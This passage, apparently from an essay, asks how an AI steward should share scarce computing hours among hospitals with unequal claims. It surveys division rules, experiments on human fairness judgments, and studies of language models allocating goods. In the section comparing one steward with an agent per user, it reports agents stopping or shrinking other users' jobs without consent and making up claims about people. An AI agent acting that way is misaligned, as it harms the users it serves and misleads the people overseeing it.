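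Claims also depend on earlier awards. In the model of *Allocating CO2 emissions*, a country's allocation in one period affects its national income, which affects its claim in the next. A poor country with a small award may grow more slowly and claim less later, so the shortage looks milder partly because that country stayed poor. Similarly, after some years without computing time, Hospital A's researchers could leave, and the hospital might stop asking for hours. A steward that updates claims from recent demand would record the drop in requests as an improvement.

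Whether past use counts as a baseline or as arrears is especially important here. Allowances based on historical emissions give more to countries that emitted more in the past. In *Estimating countries’ additional carbon accountability for closing the mitigation gap*, Hahn, Morfeldt and colleagues instead compare each country's emissions since 1990 and planned future emissions with an equal per-person share of cumulative emissions. A country that has already used more than its share owes extra cuts or carbon removal. Emissions before 1990 create no debt, so an earlier start date would increase the debts of the countries that industrialised first. A defender of 1990 could argue that governments knew about the danger by then, though the warming from older emissions continues either way.

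Unlike the river, the carbon budget doesn't refill each year, so the present generation can use up what later ones would need. E-International Relations argues that the present generation should therefore meet its responsibility to later ones by setting clear decarbonisation targets. A target limits how much of the budget the present generation may use, just as the annual limit protected later users of the prepaid hours. The time horizon is less arbitrary for carbon, since the budget only has to last until people can live well without net emissions. Nobody knows when that will be, and countries that expect it soon have a reason to use more now.

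## Which divisions people judge fair

The theorems don't settle the argument between Hospitals A and C, so the steward might ask how other people would divide the hours. Researchers have studied both what people call fair when they have no stake in the outcome and what claimants settle for when their own money is at stake. These settlements depend on how tough the claimants are and what happens if they fail to agree, as well as on what they consider fair. Uninvolved people mostly choose proportional shares, while people who bargain for themselves often end up close to an equal split.

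### Salaries, pensions and earned claims

In *Equality preference in the claims problem*, Bosmans and Schokkaert (2007) asked 548 economics and business students in Belgium and Germany to divide money among three people. The students solved nine problems, which combined three lists of claims with three amounts of money. The claims always totaled 6,000 euros, and either 4,500, 3,000 or 1,500 euros was available. One list, with claims of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, is the hospitals' problem with every number ten times larger. Another was more equal (1,500, 2,000 and 2,500), and the third was less equal (500, 2,000 and 3,500).

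Half the students read about three owners of a firm who had agreed on different salaries because they contributed different amounts of work. The owners had other income, and the firm had had one bad month. The other students read about three pensioners who were entitled to different pensions because of what they had paid in, and a government that could no longer afford those pensions. The students chose from a list of divisions that didn't name any rules. These are their choices when 1,500 euros was available for claims of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000:

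| Division | Rules that produce it | Firm | Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 500, 500 | Equal awards, Talmud | 8% | 17% |
| 333, 583, 583 | Random arrival | 3% | 12% |
| 250, 500, 750 | Proportional | 70% | 55% |
| 150, 500, 850 | None of these | 13% | 9% |
| 0, 250, 1,250 | Equal losses | 4% | 2% |

The proportional division was the most popular answer to all nine problems under both stories. But only 36% of the students with the firm story and 19% of those with the pension story followed the proportional rule in all nine. One or two percent consistently followed equal losses, and nobody consistently followed any other rule.

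Bosmans and Schokkaert therefore also used a looser test. For each student, they added up the differences in euros between the nine answers and what each rule prescribed, then matched the student with the closest rule. The proportional rule was closest for 71% of students in the firm setting and 56% in the pension setting. Equal awards, equal losses and the Talmud rule were each closest for 4% or fewer. A student's answers could still differ from the closest rule, so these percentages include students who divided proportionally most of the time but made exceptions.

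For pensions, Piniles' rule came second at 19%. It matches the Talmud rule until the money reaches half the total claimed, then divides the rest by equal awards again, up to the other half of each claim. It would give the hospitals 83⅓, 133⅓ and 183⅓ of the 400 hours, which is somewhat more equal than proportional shares.

Two intuitions help explain why the proposals of A and C did so badly. The students wanted a person with a larger claim to get strictly more, and equal awards often violates this, as when it gives B and C 150 hours each. They also disliked leaving anyone with nothing, which equal losses does to A when the supply is 200. Equal losses did much better when it left everyone with something. When 4,500 euros had to be divided among people with claims of 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500, about 30% of students took 500 from each person, although the Talmud and random arrival rules also give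 that division.

These students were dividing imaginary money, but in *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues, 2015), the decisions of 109 students at a Norwegian business school determined what people were paid. The students first earned claims over 31 short rounds. In each round, a student chose one of five "firms" and did its task, such as adding numbers or counting black squares. Reaching the target earned a claim of 15 kroner on that firm. The computer then bankrupted three of each student's firms, leaving 35%, 50% or 65% of the amount owed. It put the claimants in pairs, and students outside each pair decided how to split what was left before hearing what had happened to their own firms.

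They made 426 decisions. On average, the person with the smaller claim held 29.6% of the pair's claims and received 33.1% of the money, but individual decisions varied widely. The smaller claimant got nothing in 16% of decisions, an equal share in 21.6% (which would include any pairs with equal claims) and everything in 3.5%.

To estimate how many people held each view of fairness, Cappelen and colleagues fitted a statistical model. They assumed that every arbitrator has one of three rules in mind: proportional, equal awards or equal losses. If that rule would give the smaller claimant m out of E kroner and the arbitrator gives y, the arbitrator suffers a loss of

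(y − m)² / 2E.

Each choice is also partly random, more so for some people than for others. The shares that best fit the decisions were 85.4% for the proportional rule, 11.5% for equal losses and 3.1% for equal awards. The standard error for equal losses was 4.9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. The standard error for equal awards was 2.6 points, so the true share could be zero.

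The 85% is therefore a model's estimate, not a count of people who divided proportionally. In 14.8% of the decisions, the arbitrator broke at least one basic condition, by giving someone more than their claim (11.3%) or giving the smaller claimant strictly more than the larger one (9.4%). None of the three rules does either, so the model treats these choices as noise. Some may have been deliberate, since some arbitrators who gave everything to the smaller claimant said they felt sympathy for that person. The model also has no category for someone who likes a compromise between proportional and equal shares. When a claimant's share of the claims was one percentage point higher, the award was only about 0.7 points higher, rather than the full point that strict proportionality requires.

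The result for the proportional rule is still solid, because the model fitted far worse without it. Dropping either of the other two rules made little difference. Cappelen and colleagues also looked for people who followed the Talmud rule and found no evidence that anyone did.

### Why people hold their claims

The people in these studies cared about where claims came from as well as their size. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, tested this by giving 164 Spanish students the same numbers with six stories. The claims were 49, 46 and 5, and the amount to divide was 20. Students could choose equal awards (7.5, 7.5 and 5), proportional shares (9.8, 9.2 and 1) or equal losses (11.5, 8.5 and 0).

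| Story | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors in a failed bank | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Shareholders in the bank | 6% | 68% | 26% |
| Charities the bank had promised to support | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| Creditors of someone who died | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Sons promised money by their father | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Taxpayers with different incomes | 11% | 56% | 33% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the charities, sons and taxpayers.) Proportional division was the most popular choice in all six stories, though it led by only four points in the one about charities. About 16% of the students chose it every time, and no student chose either of the other rules every time.

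The minority views fit the details of each story. The bank had promised more to charities with greater social relevance, and 42% of students would have given nothing to the one promised the least, although the Belgian and German students disliked zero awards. In the tax story the 20 is a bill, so under equal losses the person with the lowest income pays nothing. Herrero and colleagues suggest that the support for equal awards among the sons reflects Spanish tradition, in which children share much of an estate equally. They had expected the depositor story to favour equal awards too, because bank failures are commonly settled by protecting small deposits first, but only 6% of students chose equal awards there.

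The steward's problem doesn't exactly match any of these stories. Promises of computing time resemble deposits if the hospitals paid for them, and gifts to charities if the cluster's owner based them on the importance of the research. Herrero and colleagues also mention a 2001 study by Cuadras-Morató and others, in which people judging health-care problems slightly preferred equal losses. They think this rule is appropriate when a claim's size reflects need. If Hospital C was promised 300 hours because it has the most patients to treat, its proposal might get more support than most of these figures suggest.

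Need can also count in favour of small claimants. Students in Bosmans and Schokkaert's study were more egalitarian about pensions than about salaries, especially when many of the available divisions left someone with less than 500 euros a month. That amount was close to the guaranteed minimum income in both countries, and several students wrote that everyone should have a minimum. The students seem to have cared more about whether each pensioner had enough to live on than about equality in itself.

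This would also explain why many students changed their approach as the money ran short. With claims of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros, 17% wanted pensions to be more equal than proportional shares when 4,500 euros was available, and 29% did when only 1,500 was. Bosmans and Schokkaert compared each student's choices across the three amounts available and found that between 10% and 34% moved steadily towards equality as the money fell, depending on the country, the story and the claims. In ten of the twelve groups, that share was larger than random choices would produce. Both exceptions concerned the firm with the most unequal claims, where the German students more often moved away from equality.

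The Talmud rule also moves towards equality as money runs short, but it ends in identical awards, which few students liked. A guaranteed minimum with proportional shares above it fits these answers better, since a fixed minimum takes up a larger share of the total as the total falls. The steward could follow such a rule if all three hospitals needed about the same number of hours for essential work. The pension answers are no reason to do so if A's first hours are no more urgent than C's last ones.

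Sociologists have measured need and merit separately in a survey of the Swiss population. *From principles to practice* (2025) analyses how about 1,600 people divided 18,000 Swiss francs a month among a cleaner, a nurse and a doctor who had just joined the same hospital. The survey varied the employees' other characteristics at random, so the analysis could estimate how much each one was worth to the respondents:

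| Characteristic | Change in monthly salary, in francs |
|---|---|
| Doctor instead of cleaner | +3,150 |
| Nurse instead of cleaner | +800 |
| Very committed to the job instead of not very committed | +825 |
| Two children instead of none | +300 |
| Poor health instead of good | No clear effect |
| Woman instead of man | −225 |
| Man with a Serbo-Croatian or Arabic name instead of a Swiss one | −170 to −180 |

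Respondents gave merit much more weight than need in this setting, and they treated having children, but not being ill, as a reason for higher pay. They may have given doctors more for their training and skill, or simply for their status. Nobody had a prior claim to any particular salary, so the survey can't show whether people would think a parent should get more when money is short and the others were promised it. It does show that people's ideas of a fair division can include prejudice, because respondents who were asked to divide the money as they thought just gave women less for the same work.

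Respondents' own incomes and views on inequality also affected how they divided the money. For every extra 1,000 francs of their own monthly income, they gave the doctor about 110 francs more relative to the cleaner. People who thought Swiss incomes were much too unequal moved about 490 francs from the doctor to the cleaner. A panel of high earners would have paid the cleaner less than a panel of low earners would, even though no respondent stood to gain from the division.

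### What claimants accept for themselves

In *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2004) gave the same problem to judges and to bargainers in Vienna. Two partners have been sharing 2,490 points according to performance, and now only 2,050 are left. In one version the better performer has a claim of 1,980 and the other 510, and in the second version the claims are 1,640 and 850. Fifty-nine students wrote down what they thought a neutral arbitrator would consider fair.

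Other students earned these claims in a general-knowledge quiz, where the better scorer in each pair got the larger claim. Each pair then rolled dice, which gave them a small chance of being paid in full. Otherwise they had 15 minutes to agree on how to share the 2,050 points, making whatever offers they liked over a computer network. If they didn't agree, each got only a fee for turning up. The table shows the share of the points that goes to the partner with the larger claim.

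| | Claims of 1,980 and 510 | Claims of 1,640 and 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 85.9% | 69.3% |
| Proportional | 79.5% | 65.9% |
| Equal awards | 75.1% | 58.5% |
| Plain equal split | 50% | 50% |
| Judges' average | 75.4% | 65.2% |
| Bargainers' average | 58.5% | 57.3% |

When the claims were moderately unequal, the judges' average was within a percentage point of proportional division, and 18 of the 30 judges were individually closest to that rule. When the claims were very unequal, the average almost exactly matched equal awards, but more judges were still closest to proportional division than to any other rule. Of the 29 judges in that case, 14 were closest to proportional division, seven to equal awards, four to equal losses and four to a plain equal split. The four closest to an equal split pulled the average down a long way.

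Gächter and Riedl also asked a new group of students to rank the rules while imagining that they didn't yet know which partner they would be and that the budget would often change. Of the 29 students given very unequal claims, 19 ranked the proportional rule first, as did 27 of the 31 given moderately unequal claims. Equal losses came second on average, ahead of equal awards. The wording may have affected that order, because the questionnaire called equal awards "No Loss for the Lower Claim", which makes it sound like a favour to one side.

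By contrast, bargainers whose claim was almost four times their partner's got hardly more points than those whose claim was about twice their partner's. The claims still had some effect, since pairs who bargained without claims always split the points equally.

Gächter and Riedl describe the agreements as closest to equal awards, because that rule came out best on average when they ranked the rules by closeness for each pair. But with very unequal claims, 15 of the 22 agreements were closest to a plain equal split. In the average agreement, the partner with a claim of 510 got about 850 points. A plain equal split allows this, but equal losses, proportional shares and equal awards never give anyone more than their claim. The bargainers seem to have used their claims as arguments about how to share the points rather than as limits on what each could get. There were few agreements, only nine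 in the moderate version, but the gap between judges and bargainers is large in both versions.

The threat of getting nothing probably explains much of it. Once the full claims can't be paid, either partner can refuse to agree and leave both with none of the 2,050 points, and a claim of 1,980 gives no extra power to do that. An equal split is therefore an obvious settlement. Gächter and Riedl also find that bargainers disagree about what is fair and tend to favour whatever view benefits them. If the steward released no hours until all three hospitals agreed, Hospital A could block a deal as easily as Hospital C, and the result would partly reflect that power.

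Herrero and colleagues found that changing the procedure can completely change the outcome. They had 300 students play games in groups of three. The players' claims were always 49, 46 and 5, and the amount to divide was always 20. In each of three games, one player could force the division that suited them best, and the groups reached that division at least 96% of the time. That division followed equal awards in one game, proportionality in another and equal losses in the third. Telling the players a story about a failed bank made no difference to the results.

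In the fourth game nobody had this power. Each player voted for one of the three rules. Those who voted for the winning rule received their share under it, and anyone who voted differently got nothing and paid a fine of one peseta. During the last ten of twenty rounds, all three players agreed on proportional shares 89% of the time if they had been told a story and 66% of the time if they had seen only the numbers. They almost never agreed on another rule.

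The payoffs in this game favoured proportional division, so its success among players with their own money at stake is weaker support for the rule than it appears. It was the best rule for the middle claimant and the second best for the other two, so it would have beaten either rival in a vote between selfish players. One player described it as an "intermediate solution that was neither our best nor our worst option". Herrero and colleagues chose the claims so that each player would prefer a different rule, and they acknowledge that this may have helped the proportional rule win. The stories also had an effect, which suggests that ideas about fairness helped the players coordinate, but we can't tell from the game how much.

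The hospitals would choose a different rule if each voted selfishly between equal awards and proportional shares. With 400 hours to divide, A and B both get more from equal awards, so they would outvote C.

Larger groups have also bargained over losses. In *An Experimental Game of Loss Sharing* (Gaertner, Schwettmann and Xu, 2017), four players randomly received 5, 10, 15 and 20 euros and had to give back 10 euros in total. They took turns proposing how to divide the loss until everyone agreed. If they hadn't agreed after 20 minutes, the computer picked one of the earlier proposals. Proportional division would take 1, 2, 3 and 4 euros, and equal losses would take 2.50 from each player. Equal awards would take nothing from the two poorest players, 2.50 from the third and 7.50 from the richest.

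Gaertner and colleagues could explain most proposals either by equal awards or by a formula under which a player who starts with w euros pays

2.50 + α(w − 12.50),

where 12.50 is the average starting amount. If α is 0 the losses are equal, and if it is 0.2 they are proportional. A larger α shifts more of the loss to the richer players. Since α can take different values, the good fit of this formula isn't evidence for proportional division in particular. The players also got their money by luck, so nobody could defend a larger starting amount by saying they had earned it, as the better scorers in Vienna could.

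### Whether it matters that the money is real

The gap in Vienna could mean that people give high-minded answers until real money is involved. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, tested this with judges who had nothing to gain either way. They showed 1,602 American adults descriptions of two people, including their education, working hours and earnings, and asked them to divide the pair's monthly earnings as they saw fit. They told some respondents that one of the people described was real, and that a randomly chosen respondent's decision would set that person's pay for a month. The researchers had in fact hired someone, whose pay could range from $500 to $5,700.

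The two groups gave nearly identical answers. In the five problems everybody solved, the average share given to one person differed by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The real consequences were large but unlikely, because only one answer from one respondent would count. Respondents couldn't tell which person was real, even when the researchers offered five dollars for a correct guess.

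This makes the questionnaires with imaginary money more credible, and it suggests that the bargainers in Vienna split their points so equally because the money was their own, not because it was real. The evidence is indirect, though, because Hufe and Weishaar's respondents were dividing earnings, not a shortfall in what people had been promised. Their individual answers were also only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.56 when some respondents solved the same problems again about a week later. An average over many people may therefore be more reliable than one person's opinion, and a steward that consulted a single hospital director could get a different answer the following week.

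The way researchers make people impartial also affects which divisions they propose. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) compared three methods. Some participants had a stake but didn't know which position they would occupy, as in John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance. Others had no stake but knew their own position in society. A third group had no stake and didn't know their position, and they proposed significantly more equal divisions than the other two groups. Attitudes to risk seemed to explain why people with a stake proposed less equality.

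An AI steward is most like the third group, since it will receive no hours and has no position among the hospitals. But the Vienna students ranked the rules from behind a kind of veil, and the Norwegian arbitrators had claims of their own in other firms. Both groups might have supported proportional division less strongly if they had been complete outsiders.

### Students, easy sums and small groups

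Most of the people who solved actual claims problems in these studies were students, often of economics or business. They may already have known proportional division as the usual way to pay dividends or unsecured creditors. In Norway, students who knew more about bankruptcy law gave less to the smaller claimant. Belgian and German students agreed closely, but both countries tie pensions to past contributions. That may be why so many of the students accepted unequal pensions. The Swiss and American studies covered ordinary adults, but nobody in them had a prior claim. None of these studies tested how a cross-section of the public would divide a resource that people had already been promised.

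Proportional division may also be popular because it is easy to work out. Bosmans and Schokkaert found that students chose it especially often when the claims were 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros. With 4,500 euros available for pensions, 64% chose it for those claims, but only 31% did for claims of 500, 2,000 and 3,500. They could find no economic reason for the difference and suggested that the shares were easier to calculate for the first set. Even the harder problems only required students to take three quarters, a half or a quarter of each claim.

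To divide proportionally, the judges in Vienna had to multiply two awkward numbers by 2,050/2,490. About half of them came closest to proportional division when the claims were very unequal, and 60% did when the claims were moderately unequal. When Gächter and Riedl did the arithmetic for the students who ranked the rules, 66% and 87%, respectively, put the proportional rule first. The two tasks differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that difficult arithmetic makes support for the proportional rule look lower than it is.

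The Norwegian and Viennese studies used pairs of claimants, so they couldn't distinguish support for the Talmud rule from support for random arrival. Studies of pairs also can't show how people treat a middle claimant like Hospital B, or whether they would protect one small hospital among twenty large ones. Studies with three or four claimants are a better test, but a steward might serve thousands, and proportional division could then leave many of them with too little to be useful.

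The experiments provide even less evidence about permanent shortages. In the study of salaries and pensions, the firm had one bad month, whereas the pension cuts would be lasting, and students wanted the pensions to be more equal. But the pensioners may also have had no other income, and their claims came from past contributions instead of present work. To find out how much the length of a shortage matters, researchers would have to change only how long the cuts last.

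## How current AI models divide scarce goods

A language model in charge of the hospitals' cluster might divide the hours quite differently from the students in these experiments. Researchers have begun to test how models divide things, though mostly with goods that nobody has a prior claim to. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison with people. It puts the questions from a study of 150 people to seven language models. Each person in that study imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. In one question, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236, receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to him, and has to say whether he finds this share acceptable. In other versions, he sees what every pirate received and may swap his bundle for someone else's.

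Since $73 is more than a quarter of $236, this share meets the standard known as proportionality, under which each of n people gets at least one nth of the total by their own valuation. This standard is unrelated to the proportional rule, which divides goods in proportion to people's claims, so calling it "the one-nth standard" avoids confusion. Envy-freeness is stricter and requires that nobody value another person's bundle above their own. Both standards are often impossible to meet when goods can't be split, so researchers also use looser versions, such as one that allows envy if removing a single item from the other person's bundle would end it.

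The models accepted fewer shares than people did. When respondents saw only their own bundle, people accepted 80% of the shares that met the one-nth standard or one of two looser ones, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, accepted 33%. People also distinguished less between the standards than the models did. The original study, *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025), found that people accepted 85% of shares that met the one-nth standard and 78% of those that could fall short by one item, a difference that was not statistically significant.

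The models were also more self-interested than people. When a swap would have left both pirates at least as well off, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. A fair number of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Self-interest matters more in an agent that represents one hospital than in a steward, which has no bundle of its own to improve. An agent that insists on envy-freeness could also reject a deal that its hospital would gladly have accepted.

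The wording of the question greatly changed the answers. People found 73% of shares acceptable when asked directly, but kept their bundle only 31% of the time when offered a swap. DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite, finding 25% of shares acceptable but keeping its bundle 46% of the time. Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. The models mostly checked a share against a standard of fairness when asked whether it was acceptable, but mostly calculated their own gain when offered a swap. A steward's idea of fairness could similarly change depending on whether a hospital asks "is this enough?" or "would you trade?"

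Training on the human answers didn't fix the mismatch. Phi-4, a small model, improved on some questions by learning to give the most common human answer, whatever the share. The accuracy of another small model, Gemma 3, fell by more than 40% on the swap questions. Han and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of human data available and don't rule out that such training could work.

### Dividing goods that nobody has a claim to

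In most of these studies, the people sharing the goods value them differently. Suppose Ann values a clock at 45, a desk at 20 and a lamp at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. The numbers come from Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, who use them to separate several ideas of a good division:

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann, Ben | Standard met |
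|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Desk | 45, 40 | Envy-freeness |
| Lamp | Clock | 35, 35 | Equitability |
| Clock | Desk and lamp | 45, 65 | Maximin |
| Clock and lamp | Desk | 80, 40 | Highest total value |

Equitability minimizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off person, and maximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. The first two divisions leave something unused. Every division that hands out all three goods leaves Ann or Ben envious.

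Hosseini and Khanna gave ten problems of this kind, taken from an earlier study of people, to four models from 2024. People often chose equitable divisions, while the models rarely did unless the division was also envy-free. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equitable division when they could choose from a menu instead of working one out themselves. So their first answers may have reflected what was easy to construct more than any view about fairness.

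*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different result for three of the same model families. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah generated thousands of random problems, typically with five people and fifteen goods, and asked the models for a fair division. The models achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value, but scored only 17% to 36% on the looser version of envy-freeness. A standard algorithm scored 100% on that measure and still achieved 86% of the highest possible total value.

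The size of the problems may explain the disagreement. With a few goods, a model can often avoid envy by giving each person a favourite item and discarding the rest, which is roughly what Claude did in Hosseini and Khanna's study. When fifteen goods must all go to someone, it is easier to give each item to whoever values it most, which raises the total value. Cookson and colleagues got better results from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro by stating the condition as a mathematical problem and leaving out the word "fair", but Claude still favoured total value. Newer models may well do better, but if the hospitals have agreed on a rule, the steward's instructions should still contain the formula.

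None of this shows which rule a model would apply to the hospitals, because a claims problem doesn't specify how much each party values the goods. The hours are identical, but the hospitals are entitled to different amounts. If each hospital wants as many hours as it can get, the only envy-free way to hand out all 400 is to give each 133⅓, which is more than Hospital A's claim. Proportional shares aren't envy-free because A would prefer C's 200 hours. Equitability could support either equal awards or proportional shares, depending on whether the steward equalises the hours or the fraction of each claim it meets.

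### Need, blame and output

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) comes somewhat closer to the steward's job by asking 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education. When the requests were identical except for names that suggested a race or gender, the typical model split the money equally every time. When each request also described a different situation, which made the comparison less obvious, equal splits became rare. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women from $25 to $102. The models may have split the money equally between identical requests because they recognised an obvious test of bias, or because they had learned to treat questions of that form with care.

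The reason for the need mattered much more than the name. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choice had caused it. Those people received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking, and a stated effort to recover added $795. In surveys, the public sympathises with these groups in the same order. Lukk warns that matching public sympathy is not a principle of justice, and he is concerned about models that punish people for the cause of their need. None of these people had a claim to a particular sum, so the models had little besides sympathy on which to base the amounts. But in the hospital case, it would clearly be a mistake to give B fewer hours because bad management had caused its backlog.

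In another experiment, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Each task counted as a benefit to its recipient, and each success added to the group's output. The score multiplied output per unit of cost by a measure of equality. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put output ahead of equality. But the models weren't especially good at producing output. The best reached a return of 69, while a simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best record reached 122. On the combined score, only five models beat random assignment, and none beat a rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest. Threats and temptations in the instructions also changed how the models divided the work.

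### One steward or an agent for each user

The hospitals could do without a steward and let their own AI agents divide the hours. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements. In one, a single agent served all the users. In the other, each user had an agent, and the agents could message each other. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. For example, four researchers had a budget of 100 million tokens for jobs that needed 288 million. For the first two settings, the table shows the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

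| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Token budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue of software changes | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue of software changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

Without messages, the teams sharing the token budget managed only 7% and 2%. Even with messages, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, Claude teams made up at least one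 claim about somebody in more than half of their runs. A steward would have to check any information it gets from the hospitals' agents.

The single agent's advantage seems to come largely from applying one standard to everyone. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority for the software changes, Opus 5 teams reached about 97%, with or without a leader. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the single agent. An agreed division rule might help the hospitals in the same way. Once each agent knows how many hours its hospital gets, it can schedule them without bargaining.

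These scores don't measure whether anyone's claim was respected. If Hospital A's jobs were the least valuable, the best possible score might come from giving A nothing, whatever its contract promised. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to organise the work, but it doesn't settle the choice between A's and C's proposals.

Agents built on the same model can also all make the same mistake at once. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When given one extra sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.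 If only some hospitals used such agents, those hospitals might suffer most of the harm.

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two AI agents negotiated for three rounds over how to divide intensive-care beds, medicines and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent was assigned an ethical theory, and the other was given no such guidance or was told to favour certain groups over medical need. The final division sometimes met standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone. But the first agent only partly corrected a biased partner, and it didn't reliably follow its own theory. The experiment used two older open models, so it only weakly supports leaving a division to negotiation.

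### Allocators that learn from people

Researchers can train a system to divide resources by trial and error instead of asking a language model. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), using a game in which four players paid coins into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and an allocator paid it back out. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained an allocator to win the imitators' votes. Real players then voted between this allocator and each of three standard schemes. It won 66% of votes against equal payouts and 61% against payouts in proportion to coins contributed. It won 55% against payouts based on the fraction of their own coins that players contributed, but had no reliable lead over that scheme when players started with very unequal amounts.

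An allocator trained on perfectly selfish simulated players favoured the poorer majority so heavily that the richest player stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57% of players preferred the allocator trained on imitations of people.

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a shared resource that people could exhaust. In each round, the allocator distributed resources from a pool to four players, who chose how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, up to a limit of 200 units in the pool. Equal shares encouraged players to keep everything, and only 5% of those games ended with all four still taking part. Shares in proportion to each player's last return kept more games going, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing once got nothing from then on.

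The learned allocator left players with about 150% more than the better of these two schemes, and with less inequality than the proportional one. It cut off players who returned nothing for a few rounds, then drew them back in with a generous payment. It also divided more equally when the pool was full. The researchers turned this last habit into a formula that splits a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to the last returns, with

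w = (R/200)²²,

where R is the size of the pool. At 190 units about a third of the pool goes out equally, and at 150 almost none does.

Students judging pension cuts, by contrast, tended to move towards equality as money ran short. The allocator differed because its goal was to maximise what players took home over the whole game, so when the pool was low it favoured whoever would refill it. Meeting the hospitals' claims does not replenish the cluster, and an allocator with this goal would break a promise whenever doing so raised the total. In both games, "proportional" means in proportion to what players had just put in, so neither result is evidence for or against dividing debts proportionally.

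In a later round, a retrained allocator produced more for the players than the formula did, yet they preferred the formula and judged it fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because they had read a plain explanation of how the formula worked but knew only the allocator's goal. Still, the hospitals would probably also like to be able to check their awards.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar work on auctions and taxes. The imitation players may be the most useful part of the method for the steward, who could use them to test how claimants react to a rule before real hospitals depend on it. For example, the steward could check whether proportional shares lead claimants to inflate their claims.

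### A test with real claims

Searches of recent preprints turned up no study that gave language models a set of valid claims and too little to meet them. The salary and pension questionnaire by Bosmans and Schokkaert would be a good starting point, because the students' answers are available for comparison. A researcher could give each problem to a model many times in fresh conversations, asking for amounts in half of them and offering the original menu of answers in the other half. Both formats are needed because Hosseini and Khanna found that a menu can change the answer. The researcher could first check that the awards add up to the amount available and that none exceeds its claim, then measure how far each set of answers lies from each division rule, as Bosmans and Schokkaert did.

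The test would be more revealing with less familiar numbers, such as claims of 130, 270 and 410. Claims of 100, 200 and 300 appear throughout the literature on the Talmud, so a model might remember an answer. The researcher should also describe the same shortage in two ways, as 400 hours to share equally and as a cut of 200 hours to share equally. If the model switched from A's proposal to C's, the hospitals would have good reason to reject it as a steward unless someone set the rule for it. Other versions could change the supply after the first announcement, or place the problem inside an ordinary scheduling job, because Lukk's models behaved differently when the test was less obvious.

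If a model chose proportional shares every time, the hospitals would learn that it is predictable, but they wouldn't have a new argument against A or C. The model may have picked up the habit from the same bankruptcy laws and textbooks that influenced the students. Running one model a thousand times is also no substitute for asking a thousand people. Han and colleagues found that models matched people best on questions where people already agreed with each other, and people probably don't agree on a dispute between A and C.

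A few lines of ordinary code can apply any of the main division rules exactly, so the steward hardly needs a model's judgment for that step. It needs judgment earlier, to decide whether a promise is valid, whether two contracts were made on the same terms, and whether a hospital's urgent tone reflects real urgency. A good test would therefore pair formally equal claims with more and less sympathetic stories and check that the awards stay the same.

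## Who should choose the rule when people disagree

The steward can quickly calculate any of these divisions, but that doesn't give it the authority to choose one. Hospital A still wants equal awards, and Hospital C equal losses. To choose between the rules, the steward could look to the law, an existing agreement, public opinion, the axioms, or how much good the hours would do.

### The law or agreement in force

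The argument for following existing rules is that when a contract or law sets a rule for shortages, that rule is part of what the people under it are entitled to, and a steward exists to honour entitlements, so it has no power to rewrite them. If the hospitals' contracts provided for equal losses, A would get 33⅓ of the 400 hours even if the steward preferred another rule.

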